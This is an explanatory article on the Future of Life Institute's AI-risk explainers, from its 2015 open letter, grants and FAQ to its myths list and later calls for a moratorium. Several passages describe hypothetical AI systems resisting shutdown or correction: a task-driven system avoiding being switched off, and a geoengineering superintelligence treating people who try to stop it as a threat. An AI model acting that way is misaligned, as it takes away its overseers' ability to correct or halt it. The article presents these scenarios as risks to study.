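# The Future of Life Institute's public explainers on AI risk, from the 2015 myths page to Keep the Future Human

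## The institute, its explainers and the terms they use

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce extreme risks from powerful technologies, mainly artificial intelligence (AI) but also nuclear weapons and biotechnology. It gives research grants, advises lawmakers, runs campaigns and publishes explainers, which introduce AI risk to readers with no background in it. The institute asked for research on AI safety in its early explainers, and from 2023 on it asked for limits on what companies may build.

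Five people founded the institute in 2014. The entry *Future of Life Institute* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, names them as Jaan Tallinn (a co-founder of Skype), Max Tegmark, Victoria Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. The institute's *Our history* dates the founding to May, with a launch event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), while an archived Wikipedia article, *Future of Life Institute*, gives March. Both may be right, because one copy of the institute's About page links the founding to a "first informal gathering", which could have come before the launch.

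Tegmark and Aguirre, the two founders who matter most for the explainers, are both physicists. According to the Future of Life Institute's profile page *Max Tegmark*, Tegmark does AI and physics research at MIT and wrote the bestseller *Life 3.0*. The institute's profile page *Anthony Aguirre* lists a chair in the physics of information at the University of California, Santa Cruz, work in cosmology, and a role in creating the forecasting website Metaculus. Their titles have changed. The institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) lists Tegmark as president and Aguirre as executive director. Its later staff list, *Our people*, lists Tegmark as founder and chair, and Aguirre as president and chief executive.

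That list also shows a board made up of the same five founders, so new leadership is unlikely to explain the change in what the institute asks for. The staff, however, has changed. Volunteers ran the institute in its early days, with Krakovna as their coordinator, according to the Future of Life Institute's *About us*.

The institute's first large event was a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, where AI researchers met economists, lawyers and ethicists. A grant programme for AI safety research and a podcast started the same year. A second conference, in January 2017, led to the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of rules for AI governance. Campaigning grew alongside the research. *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons, came out in November 2017, and an open letter to the European Commission on AI regulation followed in June 2020. In March 2022, Tegmark testified on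 general-purpose AI in the European Parliament. A year later, the institute published its letter calling for a pause in the training of the largest AI systems.

On its *About us* page, the institute describes its mission as guiding powerful new technologies so that they benefit life and don't cause disasters on a huge scale. Its web pages give different figures for its current size. *About us* gives a full-time staff of "20+", the footer under the institute's articles gives "35+", and *Our people* lists 40 names, including Aguirre's. Some of the 40 are fellows or advisers, so the footer is probably closest to the number of full-time posts. Of the 40, 23 work on policy and seven in operations and grants.

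### The terms

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay against building the most capable kinds of AI, uses three of its early chapters to explain how AI works and define the main terms. A standard computer program is a list of instructions for a task, while the essay defines an AI system as one that learns from data or experience to perform its task.

Narrow AI does one task or a small family of tasks. The face-recognition software that unlocks a phone may identify the owner better than a human guard would, but it cannot plan a holiday. *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the most general of the Future of Life Institute's introductory pages, gives facial recognition, internet search and driving as examples.

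Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, meaning tasks a person does by thinking. A single such system could stand in for anyone who works at a computer, whether the task was doing the accounts, drafting a contract or learning an unfamiliar program. The institute's definitions differ on how capable the system must be. The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) describes general AI as working "roughly at or above human level", whereas the benefits-and-risks page describes AGI as a system that "would outperform humans at nearly every cognitive task". A system that only matched human performance would therefore be AGI under the FAQ's definition but not under the other page's.

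Aguirre draws the boundary with different criteria. *We must not build AI to replace humans*, on the website for his essay *Keep the Future Human*, singles out systems that combine high levels of intelligence, generality and autonomy. A highly intelligent and general program that acts only when a person directs each step would not be autonomous enough to qualify.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability, including that of groups of experts, at essentially all cognitive tasks. No grandmaster can now expect to beat a strong chess program, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead over people in medicine, law, engineering and persuasion at the same time. On its position page, the Future of Life Institute uses both "artificial superintelligence" and "superhuman AGI" to mean general-purpose AI that is smarter than humans, which is a lower bar. The institute supports a moratorium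 on building such systems, and its broader definition means the moratorium would cover more of them.

Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people want. The Future of Life Institute illustrates misalignment with a passenger who tells an obedient car to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit, chased by helicopters. The car followed the order literally instead of doing what the passenger meant.

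Compute is the computation used to train or run an AI system. Engineers measure the total in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations, and the rate in FLOP/s, the number of operations per second. A machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP in a day (86,400 seconds). Compute matters to the later explainers because regulators could measure it far more easily than intelligence and could cap it, as Aguirre proposes.

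### The main texts

The sequence begins with the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), an open letter that its founders prepared with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and other researchers. The institute's early explainers include the FAQ, the benefits-and-risks page and *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, a list of common misconceptions. The 2023 pause letter concerned systems larger than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released shortly before. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 31,810 signatures for the pause letter. The newest text is *A Better Path for AI*, a series of essays that Aguirre discusses in the institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements*.

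| Text | Date | Author | Intended reader | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Research Priorities* open letter | January 2015 | Future of Life Institute, with Russell and other researchers | AI researchers | More research on making AI robust and beneficial |
| AI FAQ | 12 October 2015 | Future of Life Institute | People who had heard of the letter or read the news about it | An early start on safety research |
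| Benefits-and-risks page | Undated; opening in circulation by September 2017 | Future of Life Institute | General public | Support for safety research |
| Myths list | Undated; not before January 2015 | Future of Life Institute; writer unnamed | General public | A debate without the usual misconceptions; early safety research |
| Pause letter | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | AI companies and laboratories | Six months without training models larger than GPT-4 |
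| Position page | 27 May 2024 | Future of Life Institute | Policymakers and the public | A pause, and a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 5 March 2025 | Aguirre | General readers and policymakers | Compute oversight and caps, stricter liability, safety standards |
| Statement on Superintelligence | October 2025 | Future of Life Institute | General public | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
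| *A Better Path for AI* | May 2026 | Aguirre | General readers and policymakers | AI tools under human control, with liability, guardrails and international cooperation |

Few of these texts name their readers, so the audiences in the fourth column are mostly inferred from tone and format. The pause letter is an exception, since it calls on "all AI labs". Aguirre also offers a scrolling summary of *Keep the Future Human* that takes only a few minutes to read, which is good evidence that the essay is meant for non-specialists.

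### Positions, letters and essays

The texts do not all express the views of the same people. Official positions express those of the Future of Life Institute. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, its policy team and board decide these positions, and donors have no role except for Tallinn, who sits on the board. The 2024 position page is the clearest example of an official position. A sentence on the benefits-and-risks page that begins "FLI's position is" also counts as one, although it appears in an introduction for beginners.

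A signed letter draws its authority from its signatories. Those of the 2015 letter were a very mixed group, including Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory; Demis Hassabis of DeepMind; Jen-Hsun Huang, Nvidia's chief executive; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They could all sign because the letter recommended research and restricted nobody. Signatories agree only to a letter's text, not to what the institute adds later. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the staff noted that they had prepared the answers themselves and that signatories might not share the views in them.

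The number of signatures on the 2015 letter has some value as evidence, but less than it appears to. The Future of Life Institute says that every published signature goes through an email check, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by a staff member. Staff took a further step, such as contacting the signer directly or finding a public declaration, only for the signatures marked "verified".

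An essay by an officer of the institute presents the author's own views. *Keep the Future Human* includes a disclaimer describing the work as Aguirre's opinion, compatible with the institute's official position but not a statement of it. The specific compute caps in the essay are therefore Aguirre's proposals, while the 15-year moratorium is the institute's. In practice, the essay is less separate from the institute than the disclaimer suggests. Tegmark, Tallinn and several staff members commented on the manuscript, and the 2024 position page lists an earlier essay by Aguirre, *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, among the institute's own work.

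*A Better Path for AI* is harder to attribute. The podcast's show notes call it "his essay series", meaning Aguirre's. The launch announcement uses the first person plural ("Today we're publishing the roadmap"), at least in the version reposted in *The biggest AI companies are racing to replace humans* (Donline, 2026). Donline is a blog whose owner had signed the Pro-Human AI Declaration, a statement of principles from earlier in 2026 on which the essays build. A repost is weak evidence of who "we" are, so without a statement from the board or the policy team, it is safer to treat the essays as Aguirre's.

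### Why the dates are uncertain

The publication date on an institute page can be wrong by months. The page for the 2015 letter is dated 28 October 2015, but Galef (2015) announced the letter on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, which already listed coverage by the BBC and others. The October date probably reflects later work on the website. The position page is dated 27 May 2024, but the institute's timeline lists it under June and describes it as an "updated" statement, which implies an earlier version. The superintelligence statement came out in October 2025, but the Future of Life Institute lists it under 22 September.

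Other explainers are undated, and their wording gives little help in dating them. The benefits-and-risks page refers to AI milestones that experts had thought decades away "merely five years ago", but gives no year to count back from. One passage cites a poll from the Puerto Rico conference, so it dates from January 2015 or later. SwissCognitive (2017), a website that republishes articles on AI, carried the opening paragraphs on 21 September 2017, so they were written by then. Staff may have written or altered the rest of the page at another time.

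The institute alters pages without notice. The myths list appears both on its own page and within the benefits-and-risks page, in nearly identical versions. One has the typo "with great certainly", which is corrected in the other, and their reading lists differ by one video. A first-person line expressing sympathy for the roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests a single writer, but neither page names one. The pause FAQ does include a warning that it is a "live document". A "first published" date on an archived FAQ page shows when some version went online, but not whether the answers have changed since.

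Some text on the institute's website is out of date. Aguirre's profile gives his title as "President and CEO" at the top and "Executive Director" in the biography below. The benefits-and-risks page still describes AI "today" as narrow, although the institute's 2024 position page refers to existing general-purpose systems. The most misleading outdated text concerns policy. Both the benefits-and-risks page and *Our people* still say that the way to a good future with AI is to support safety research and "not to impede" the technology, although the institute has since called for a pause and a moratorium. In 2026, both pages state this view in the present tense and don't mark it as an earlier policy.

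## The 2015 open letter and its question-and-answer page

The open letter of January 2015 grew out of a conference that the Future of Life Institute held in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January. According to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the organisers wanted to find research that would increase the benefits of AI while avoiding its pitfalls. Their scientific committee had eleven members, including the three founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory owned by Google, and senior researchers at Google and Microsoft. The AI industry was therefore involved in the institute's first large event. Tallinn alone paid for the conference, which 79 people attended, according to the institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016).

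The sessions covered AI's effect on the economy, the prospects for human-level AI, the law for autonomous systems, and the "intelligence explosion", in which an AI system improves itself so fast that it soon becomes far more capable than people. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, spoke about the intelligence explosion alongside Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*. The organisers barred reporters, and nobody could share a talk or remark without the speaker's permission. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose staff attended, thought the conference led many prominent people with no earlier interest in AI safety to take it more seriously.

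### The letter

The letter was already circulating at the conference, according to a note by an attendee from the Future of Humanity Institute (2015), a research group at Oxford. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk counted over 70 signatories when the letter became public on 11 January (*Open Letter for Robust AI Research*, 2015). The number reached 8,600 by the end of the year, and the Future of Life Institute now shows 11,251.

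The letter's argument takes only a few paragraphs. Shared theory, more data and faster computers had brought AI successes in tasks such as speech recognition and image classification. Once such a technique earns money, even a small improvement is worth a lot, which attracts more investment and speeds up research. AI's effect on society would therefore probably grow. The benefits could be huge, perhaps including an end to disease and poverty, so the signatories thought it timely to study how to get them and avoid "potential pitfalls". They recommended more research on making AI robust and beneficial, and summed up the aim as "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not use the words "superintelligence", "extinction" or "regulation".

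Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind modern AI, signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, as did Elon Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. *AI Magazine* reprinted it at the end of 2015 under ten names, none of them belonging to a founder of the institute.

It is less clear what the signatories thought they were endorsing. Loss of control over advanced AI appears only in the attached research document, as one topic among many. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues that there is reason for concern either way. If the signatories meant to support research on loss of control, that was expert support for taking the risk seriously, and if they didn't, people well placed to examine the question had failed to do so. The second half of this argument is weak, since someone can support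 a broad research programme without commenting on every item in an attachment. And if both answers count as grounds for concern, the signatures do little to settle how serious the risk is.

### The research priorities

Russell, Tegmark and Daniel Dewey of the Future of Humanity Institute wrote the published version of the Future of Life Institute's research-priorities document and divided it into short-term and long-term work.

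"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" begins its short-term part with economics. It calls for forecasts of which jobs machines would take over and in what order, and for studies of policies such as a basic income. It also casts doubt on whether GDP per head would still be a good measure of benefit in a heavily automated economy. On law, it notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, carmakers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. It raises the questions of whether a ban on autonomous weapons could rest on a precise definition of autonomy and whether anyone could enforce it. It also lists tests for judging any AI policy, including whether regulators could verify compliance and whether the policy would stifle desirable technology. In 2015, then, the institute treated legal limits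 on AI as a subject for study.

The computer science falls into four areas:

- **Verification** means proving that a system has certain formal properties. ("Did I build the system right?")
- **Validity** means making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements has no unwanted effects. ("Did I build the right system?")
- **Security** means preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
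- **Control** means keeping people able to intervene after the system starts running.

The difference between verification and validity is easiest to see in a proof. A verification theorem states that if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, the system's behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The proof can be correct and the system still harmful, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ describes the wrong goal. A proof about a car on dry roads, for instance, guarantees nothing on ice. For the wrong goal, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container onto the floor and cleans up the same dirt again and again. The requirement should have been a clean floor. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because "beneficial" has no formal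 definition to check ψ against.

In its long-term part, "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" applied the same four headings to much more capable systems. Under security, it considered "containers" that would confine an AI system whose behaviour nobody could yet trust. Under control, it explained that a system that picks whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot finish the task once it has stopped. This problem comes up again in the later explainers. The paper recommended research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist shutdown or changes to their goals.

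They justified this work by comparing it to home insurance, which is worth buying even if a fire is unlikely. They argued that the chance of human-level AI only had to be more than negligible, and that confident denials had a poor record. The physicist Ernest Rutherford, for example, dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The insurance comparison supports the modest investment in research that they wanted, but it would not be enough to justify a drastic measure such as a ban, for which the size of the probability matters much more. They also quoted a 2008–09 expert panel that was sceptical about an intelligence explosion but still wanted more research, and they firmly rejected the label "anti-AI".

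### Musk's gift and the first grants

On 15 January, Musk promised the institute $10 million for research. Siegel's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) quoted his reason, that leading AI researchers were saying safety was important and he agreed with them. According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *CSER advisor Elon Musk funds $10M research programme* (2015), most of the money was for technical work and the rest for fields such as economics, law and ethics.

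The institute set aside $6 million for a first round of grants, and about 300 applicants asked for a total of $105 million. Because there were more good proposals than money, Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. On 1 July, the institute announced about $7 million in grants to 37 teams (Kumar, 2015, *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*). The institute kept the remaining $4 million of Musk's gift for whichever areas turned out most promising.

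The Future of Life Institute's annual report lists every grant. The totals below come from adding up that list.

| Kind of grant | Number | Total | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects | 32 | $4,756,023 | Russell on value alignment ($342,727); Manuela Veloso on AI that explains its decisions ($200,000); Heather Roff on human control of autonomous weapons ($136,918) |
| Research centre | 1 | $1,500,000 | A strategic research centre under Bostrom, shared by Oxford and Cambridge |
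| Conferences and education | 4 | $448,807 | Moshe Vardi's meeting on AI and the future of work ($69,000) |

The list adds up to $6.7 million, although the same report gives a total of $7.1 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* puts the total at $6.5 million. The $7.1 million figure is close to the money available from the two donors, so it may be the budget rather than the sum of the awards.

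Only two of the 32 research projects have "superintelligence" in the title, and together they received $350,000, about 5% of the listed total. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) linked the grant for Bostrom's centre to the long-term prospect of machines smarter than people. Including that grant raises the share to just over a quarter. Most of the other projects were about making AI systems more reliable, more transparent or easier to check.

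Tegmark explained the programme in an interview carried by Malay Mail (2015). He described a race between the growing power of technology and people's wisdom in managing it, and said that all the investment so far had gone into the power. He was arguing for more spending on safety and did not propose slowing the technology down.

The results were mixed. After a year and a half, Open Philanthropy cited the institute's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops. It judged that six of the eight projects that had probably depended on its money had gone fairly well, and that the other two had made less progress than expected. Its staff had also become more worried that some researchers would describe their existing work as safety research to get a grant.

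### The press coverage

Some reporters made the letter sound far more frightening than it was. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) accused CNET and BBC News of turning an even-handed document into a warning of doom. It complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter, and that reporters kept reusing grim remarks by Musk and Hawking, who were not AI researchers. Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who had contributed to both the letter and the research document, told the magazine that one purpose of the letter was to calm the hysteria. He was more worried about software that is faulty or goes too far, such as a mortgage company's system that violates an applicant's privacy by searching too deeply through personal data. Krakovna was alarmed that the coverage dealt almost entirely with superintelligence.

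The headlines about Musk's money were even further in tone from the letter's "potential pitfalls". The Christian Science Monitor ran *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015), and Engadget wrote that the gift would keep AI "from going full Skynet", a reference to the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. The July grants got similar headlines. The Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* has an alarming title but gives a sober account of sums and projects. The school, which housed one of the winning institutes, had probably reposted a news story.

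CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly*, by contrast, quoted the letter, though its subheading mentioned AI "developing beyond human control".

Popular Science was right about the letter but too quick to dismiss the worry about superintelligence. The research document has a long section on very capable systems, and the conference had included a three-hour session on the intelligence explosion. After Musk announced his gift, the magazine added an update admitting that it had underplayed the institute's interest in acting on superintelligence. In a video about the gift, Musk had described scenarios from which human civilisation does not recover.

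The institute does not seem to have minded the publicity at first. Galef listed BBC and CNET stories as sample coverage of the letter without criticising them, and *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program* (Galef, 2015) included The Christian Science Monitor in a similar list. Open Philanthropy was pleased with how the publicity had gone overall, but pointed out that the volunteer-run institute had no public relations professional working on the grants.

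### The AI FAQ

The institute replied to the coverage in its AI FAQ. The FAQ is dated 12 October 2015, but so is the page about the January conference, so that may only be the day when staff put both pages on a new website. Some answers could be older, but the one about autonomous weapons refers to an open letter from July 2015.

The Future of Life Institute answers sixteen questions on the page. It first says who wrote the letter, then explains that the letter covers both narrow and general AI. It supports a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. It says AI was suddenly in the news because progress had been faster than experts expected for about five years and large companies were investing heavily. The benefits it mentions include an end to menial work and much better health.

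The institute's main worry was that powerful AI systems might not do what people want. Their makers might design them badly, someone might subvert them, or they might follow an instruction too literally, like the genies in stories about wishes. The institute did not claim to know how large the danger was. AI might turn out like the internet, with vast benefits and fairly small risks, or like nuclear technology, where the risks had so far been enormous compared with the benefits. The institute also did not know when, or even if, machines would match people at all cognitive tasks, though most AI researchers at the Puerto Rico conference thought this would more likely than not happen this century.

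The institute responds to the suggestion that AI is just a tool by saying that builders give a system its goal but often not its method. A system told to reduce San Francisco's traffic whatever the consequences might close the bridges every morning, which would defeat the purpose of helping people get around. The institute says work should start early because narrow systems already raised questions about jobs, cars and weapons, and because experts disagreed about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Its last answer adds that learning to design superintelligent systems robustly will probably take decades.

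The next answers deal with ideas familiar from films. The institute says AI need not be malevolent to do harm, since harm can follow logically from a harmless-looking goal, and people might not be able to unplug a system that treats attempts to control it as obstacles. A human-level AI wouldn't need a robot body, because with an internet connection it could make money, hack computers and pay people to act for it. The institute says it doesn't know whether some designs are safer than others. Whether people could stay in control is also an open question, because they run the planet as its most intelligent species and might not keep that position.

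The last question is whether superintelligence distracts from more pressing problems, such as surveillance and unemployment. The institute answers that both kinds of problem matter, and calls the "alarmist media framing" unhelpful for either. Instead of the *Terminator* story, it describes a superintelligent system whose goals are neutral or kind but badly specified. This differs from the press's account in how a disaster might happen, but hardly in how bad it might be. The institute also doesn't explain why attention to one problem wouldn't reduce attention to the other. It calls research on superintelligence an important part of the open letter, but Selman had told Popular Science that it was "not that big of a worry for us".

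The coverage probably helped create the demand for explainers that correct myths. Several of the FAQ's questions already address popular misconceptions, such as the ideas that AI must be malevolent or needs a robot body. In the July announcement, Kumar quoted Tegmark as saying that the danger of the *Terminator* scenario was that it distracted people from the real issues. According to GiveWell, the institute's call for proposals had also invited short courses on AI for journalists. Still, no statement by the institute links its later list of myths to the coverage of January 2015, so the connection is an inference from the timing and the overlap in subjects. Reporters were also quoting Musk's and Hawking's warnings before the letter existed.

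## The benefits-and-risks page and its list of myths

About a month after the FAQ, the institute published *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a broader introduction to AI for the general public. The page covers what AI is, why safety research is worth supporting, how AI could cause harm and why the subject was suddenly in the news. It then lists common myths, which the institute also publishes as a separate page. The introduction is available in six other languages, including Chinese and Russian, and in 2026 the institute still counted it as essential reading.

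Neither page shows a date, but the Future of Life Institute's *Our content*, an index of its publications, gives 14 November 2015 for the introduction and 7 August 2016 for the myths list. The website's dates are not always reliable, but two other websites copied the introduction without the myths. The copy by Pressenza, a news agency, stops before the point where the myths would begin. Futurism's *What is AI?* is better evidence, because it goes straight from the last paragraph before the myths to the reading list that now follows them. Both copies are undated, but they are consistent with the introduction appearing first and the myths being added later. The introduction refers to milestones that experts wrongly thought were decades away "merely five years ago", which would be about 2010 if the November date is right.

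Tegmark probably wrote the myths list. The list appears in the Future of Life Institute's archive of his posts, which fits its first-person line about Rodney Brooks. The archive isn't conclusive, since it also includes general website pages, such as "About Environment", that he may have posted but not written. The archive has no entry for 14 November 2015, so the author of the introduction is unknown.

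The introduction had a short predecessor, the Future of Life Institute's *About Artificial Intelligence*, which the archive dates to 23 October 2015. It consists of two sentences and a long reading list. The first sentence asks how people can benefit from AI "without being replaced on the job market and perhaps altogether". The new page opened more hopefully, with a remark by Tegmark that everything people love about civilisation is a product of intelligence. The Institute's January letter has a similar line. The new page kept the old reading list, including all 14 media articles in the same order. Although the page came to complain about alarming headlines, its list includes a few, such as "Artificial Intelligence could kill us all".

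### Later changes to the text

In February 2018 a blog copied the page under its original title, *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*. The copy is useful only as an imperfect record of the wording. It repeats several paragraphs, breaks off after the introduction to the myths, and lacks a comparison with ants that both undated copies have. Where it overlaps with the current page, the text is the same, including typos such as "a ambitious geoengineering project" and "AI researches".

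The Future of Life Institute has since added two boxes. One links to a community of researchers who work on AI's existential risks. The other warns that autonomous weapons technology "is already here". The weapons box is unfortunately placed, because it separates two examples of unintended harm, by a car and a geoengineering system, from the paragraph that refers back to them. That paragraph begins "As these examples illustrate" and explains that the concern about advanced AI is competence, not malevolence, but it now follows a box about machines built to kill people.

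The reading list has changed more than the text. It includes Tegmark's *Life 3.0* and talks from the institute's 2017 conference, neither of which existed in November 2015.

### Two ways AI could cause harm

The institute writes that experts consider two scenarios most likely, but it does not name the experts or cite a survey. In both scenarios, the AI feels no love or hatred.

In the first scenario, people program an AI system to do something devastating. The example is autonomous weapons, which the wrong person could use to kill large numbers of people. An arms race could also lead to a war that nobody planned. Designers would make the weapons very hard to switch off so that an enemy couldn't disable them, but this might also prevent their own side from regaining control. Even narrow AI poses this danger, which grows as systems become more intelligent and autonomous.

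In the second scenario, people give an AI system a beneficial goal and it finds a destructive way to reach it. The car that races to the airport is a mild example. A more serious one is a superintelligent system in charge of a geoengineering project (a deliberate change to the planet's climate or environment). Suppose its goal is to lower the global temperature. Its instructions don't mention rivers, crops or wildlife, so it has no reason to protect them, and the quickest method may ruin them as a side effect. When people try to stop it, it treats their attempt as "a threat to be met", because it can't lower the temperature once it has been stopped.

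The car example illustrates well how literal obedience goes wrong, but it differs greatly from the geoengineering example. The passenger notices the problem at once, suffers little and can word the order better next time. A planetary disaster would require a system powerful enough to act on that scale, no effective limits on its methods, and people unable to stop it once it had started. The institute argues that people might be unable to stop such a system, but it assumes the first two conditions.

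The page takes its argument for why AI might become superintelligent from the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good pointed out that designing AI is a cognitive task, so a system better than people at all cognitive tasks would also be better at designing AI, and the system it designed would be better still. If this continued, it would lead to an intelligence explosion. The institute concludes that people must align an AI system's goals with their own before it becomes superintelligent. It says only that the process could "potentially" happen, which is sensible because each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

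Some AI researchers think the second scenario contradicts itself. In Gizmodo's *Everything You Know About Artificial Intelligence Is Wrong*, Richard Loosemore imagines an AI system that knows its urge to destroy humanity comes from a design fault and acts on it anyway. A system that accepted such a contradiction, he argues, would have made similar mistakes throughout its existence and would be too stupid to be harmful. Peter McIntyre and Stuart Armstrong, of the Future of Humanity Institute, replied that AI systems are largely bound by their programming.

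Brooks similarly objects that a program clever enough to subvert society in pursuit of human goals would have to understand the problems it was causing. In his October 2019 article *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, Russell accepts that the program may well understand them. If the best plan for reaching a goal harms people, it must damage something the goal left out, and a machine that pursues only the goal has no reason to take that damage into account.

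Russell has the stronger argument, because a machine could know that an order was badly worded and still carry it out, as officials sometimes do with rules they think are foolish. But his reply applies to machines that pursue a fixed goal, which he calls the "standard model" of AI. A machine built to find out what people want would have a reason to stop if it knew the order was a mistake, which is why Russell wants engineers to abandon the standard model. The second scenario is therefore a warning about one way of building AI, and how worrying it is depends on whether companies keep building AI that way.

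### The ten myths

The myths list is about mistakes in the public debate. The Future of Life Institute wanted people to spend less time on "pseudo-controversies" and more on questions that divide experts. Conn, a member of its staff, had already corrected two articles in the magazine Slate that she considered full of inaccuracies about AI safety (*When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, April 2016).

The list has ten myths in three groups, if the denial that superhuman AI is physically possible counts as part of the second myth.

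| Group | Myth | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | Superhuman AI will certainly arrive this century | Nobody knows, and enthusiasts have often promised too much |
| Timelines | It certainly won't arrive this century, or is physically impossible | Confident denials have a poor record, and no law of physics rules it out |
| Timelines | People who worry about it think it is only a few years away | Most of them guess that it is at least decades away |
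| Controversy | Only Luddites who know little about AI are worried | Leading AI researchers are worried too |
| Controversy | Support for safety research is hugely controversial | A modest investment is justified if the risk is more than negligible |
| Risks | The danger is that AI will become conscious | What AI does matters to people's safety, and what it feels does not |
| Risks | The danger is that AI will turn evil | The danger is great competence combined with the wrong goals |
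| Risks | The main concern is robots | An intelligent system needs only an internet connection |
| Risks | Machines can't have goals | Machines can behave as if they were pursuing a goal |
| Risks | Machines can't control people | Intelligence makes control possible |

### When superhuman AI might arrive

The first two myths are opposite certainties, and the institute answers each with forecasts that turned out wrong. It quotes the enthusiasts the proposal for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, in which John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues expected ten men to make a significant advance in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. In reply to the sceptics, it repeats Rutherford's "moonshine" remark and adds that the British Astronomer Royal Richard Woolley called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" in 1956.

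A few famous mistakes show that experts can be confidently wrong, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens, because anyone could collect an equally long list of sceptics who were right. The institute starts such a list by mentioning fusion power plants and flying cars. The two sets of examples are most useful together, as reasons to distrust certainty in either direction.

The institute answers the claim that superhuman AI is impossible by arguing that a brain consists of quarks and electrons arranged to work as a powerful computer, and that no law of physics forbids a better arrangement. Russell used the same reasoning in 2019 against a report by AI100, a long-running study of AI based at Stanford, which had called superhuman robots probably impossible. He could not imagine what evidence would show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms the human brain. The argument is sound,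 but it shows only that superhuman AI is possible, and engineers could take ten years or a thousand to find the right arrangement.

The Future of Life Institute uses polls as evidence on timing. In these polls, researchers usually say when they expect human-level AI to be at least 50% likely. The median answer at the Puerto Rico conference was 2045, though some guessed hundreds of years or more. The introduction cites the same conference for the claim that most researchers expected human-level AI before 2060, which is compatible with that median. The Institute doesn't mention on either page that the respondents had accepted an invitation to a conference on AI's future and its risks, and so probably took advanced AI more seriously than their colleagues did. The poll was also about human-level AI, whereas the myths are about superhuman AI, which would follow soon after only if Good was right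 about self-improvement.

The institute concludes from the polls that "the world's leading experts disagree, so we simply don't know". That is a fair answer to people who are certain, but it is a little too modest as a summary. If half of a group of specialists give even odds of human-level AI within thirty years, that matters a great deal for planning.

The third myth is that people who worry about superhuman AI expect it within a few years. According to the institute, most of them guessed in 2016 that it was decades away. They still thought it wise to start safety research as long as nobody was 100% sure it wouldn't arrive this century. Taken literally, that standard is too low, because a one-in-a-billion chance would meet it. The institute's better reason is that the research may take decades, so researchers should begin well before "some programmers drinking Red Bull decide to switch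 one on".

Russell later made this argument with an asteroid analogy. If astronomers found an asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people wouldn't wait until 2068 to prepare, because they couldn't know in advance how long the preparations would take. The analogy is right about when to start, though AI researchers can't calculate a date as astronomers can from an orbit.

Russell was responding to Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher who had compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell considers the comparison false because nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies and governments already spend enormous sums on making AI more capable. He suggests comparing AI research to a plan to move humanity to Mars with no thought for what people would breathe there. Ng's line is also in the myths list, where the institute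 treats it far more gently. It says that a person who knew only this quotation might wrongly conclude that Ng didn't care about AI safety, when he expected advanced AI later and so gave priority to short-term problems. The two responses are compatible, since the institute explains Ng's priorities and Russell attacks the argument for them. Ng's expectation that AI will arrive late is a reasonable ground for waiting if safety research takes only a few years, but a much weaker one if it takes decades.

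### Luddites and the press

The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, and their name is now an insult for people who oppose new technology. When Russell mentioned at the Puerto Rico conference that some people regarded those worried about AI as Luddites, the audience laughed loudly. The institute offers this as evidence against the myth, but laughter at a conference on AI safety is weak evidence, and the signatures of AI researchers on the January letter were much stronger evidence.

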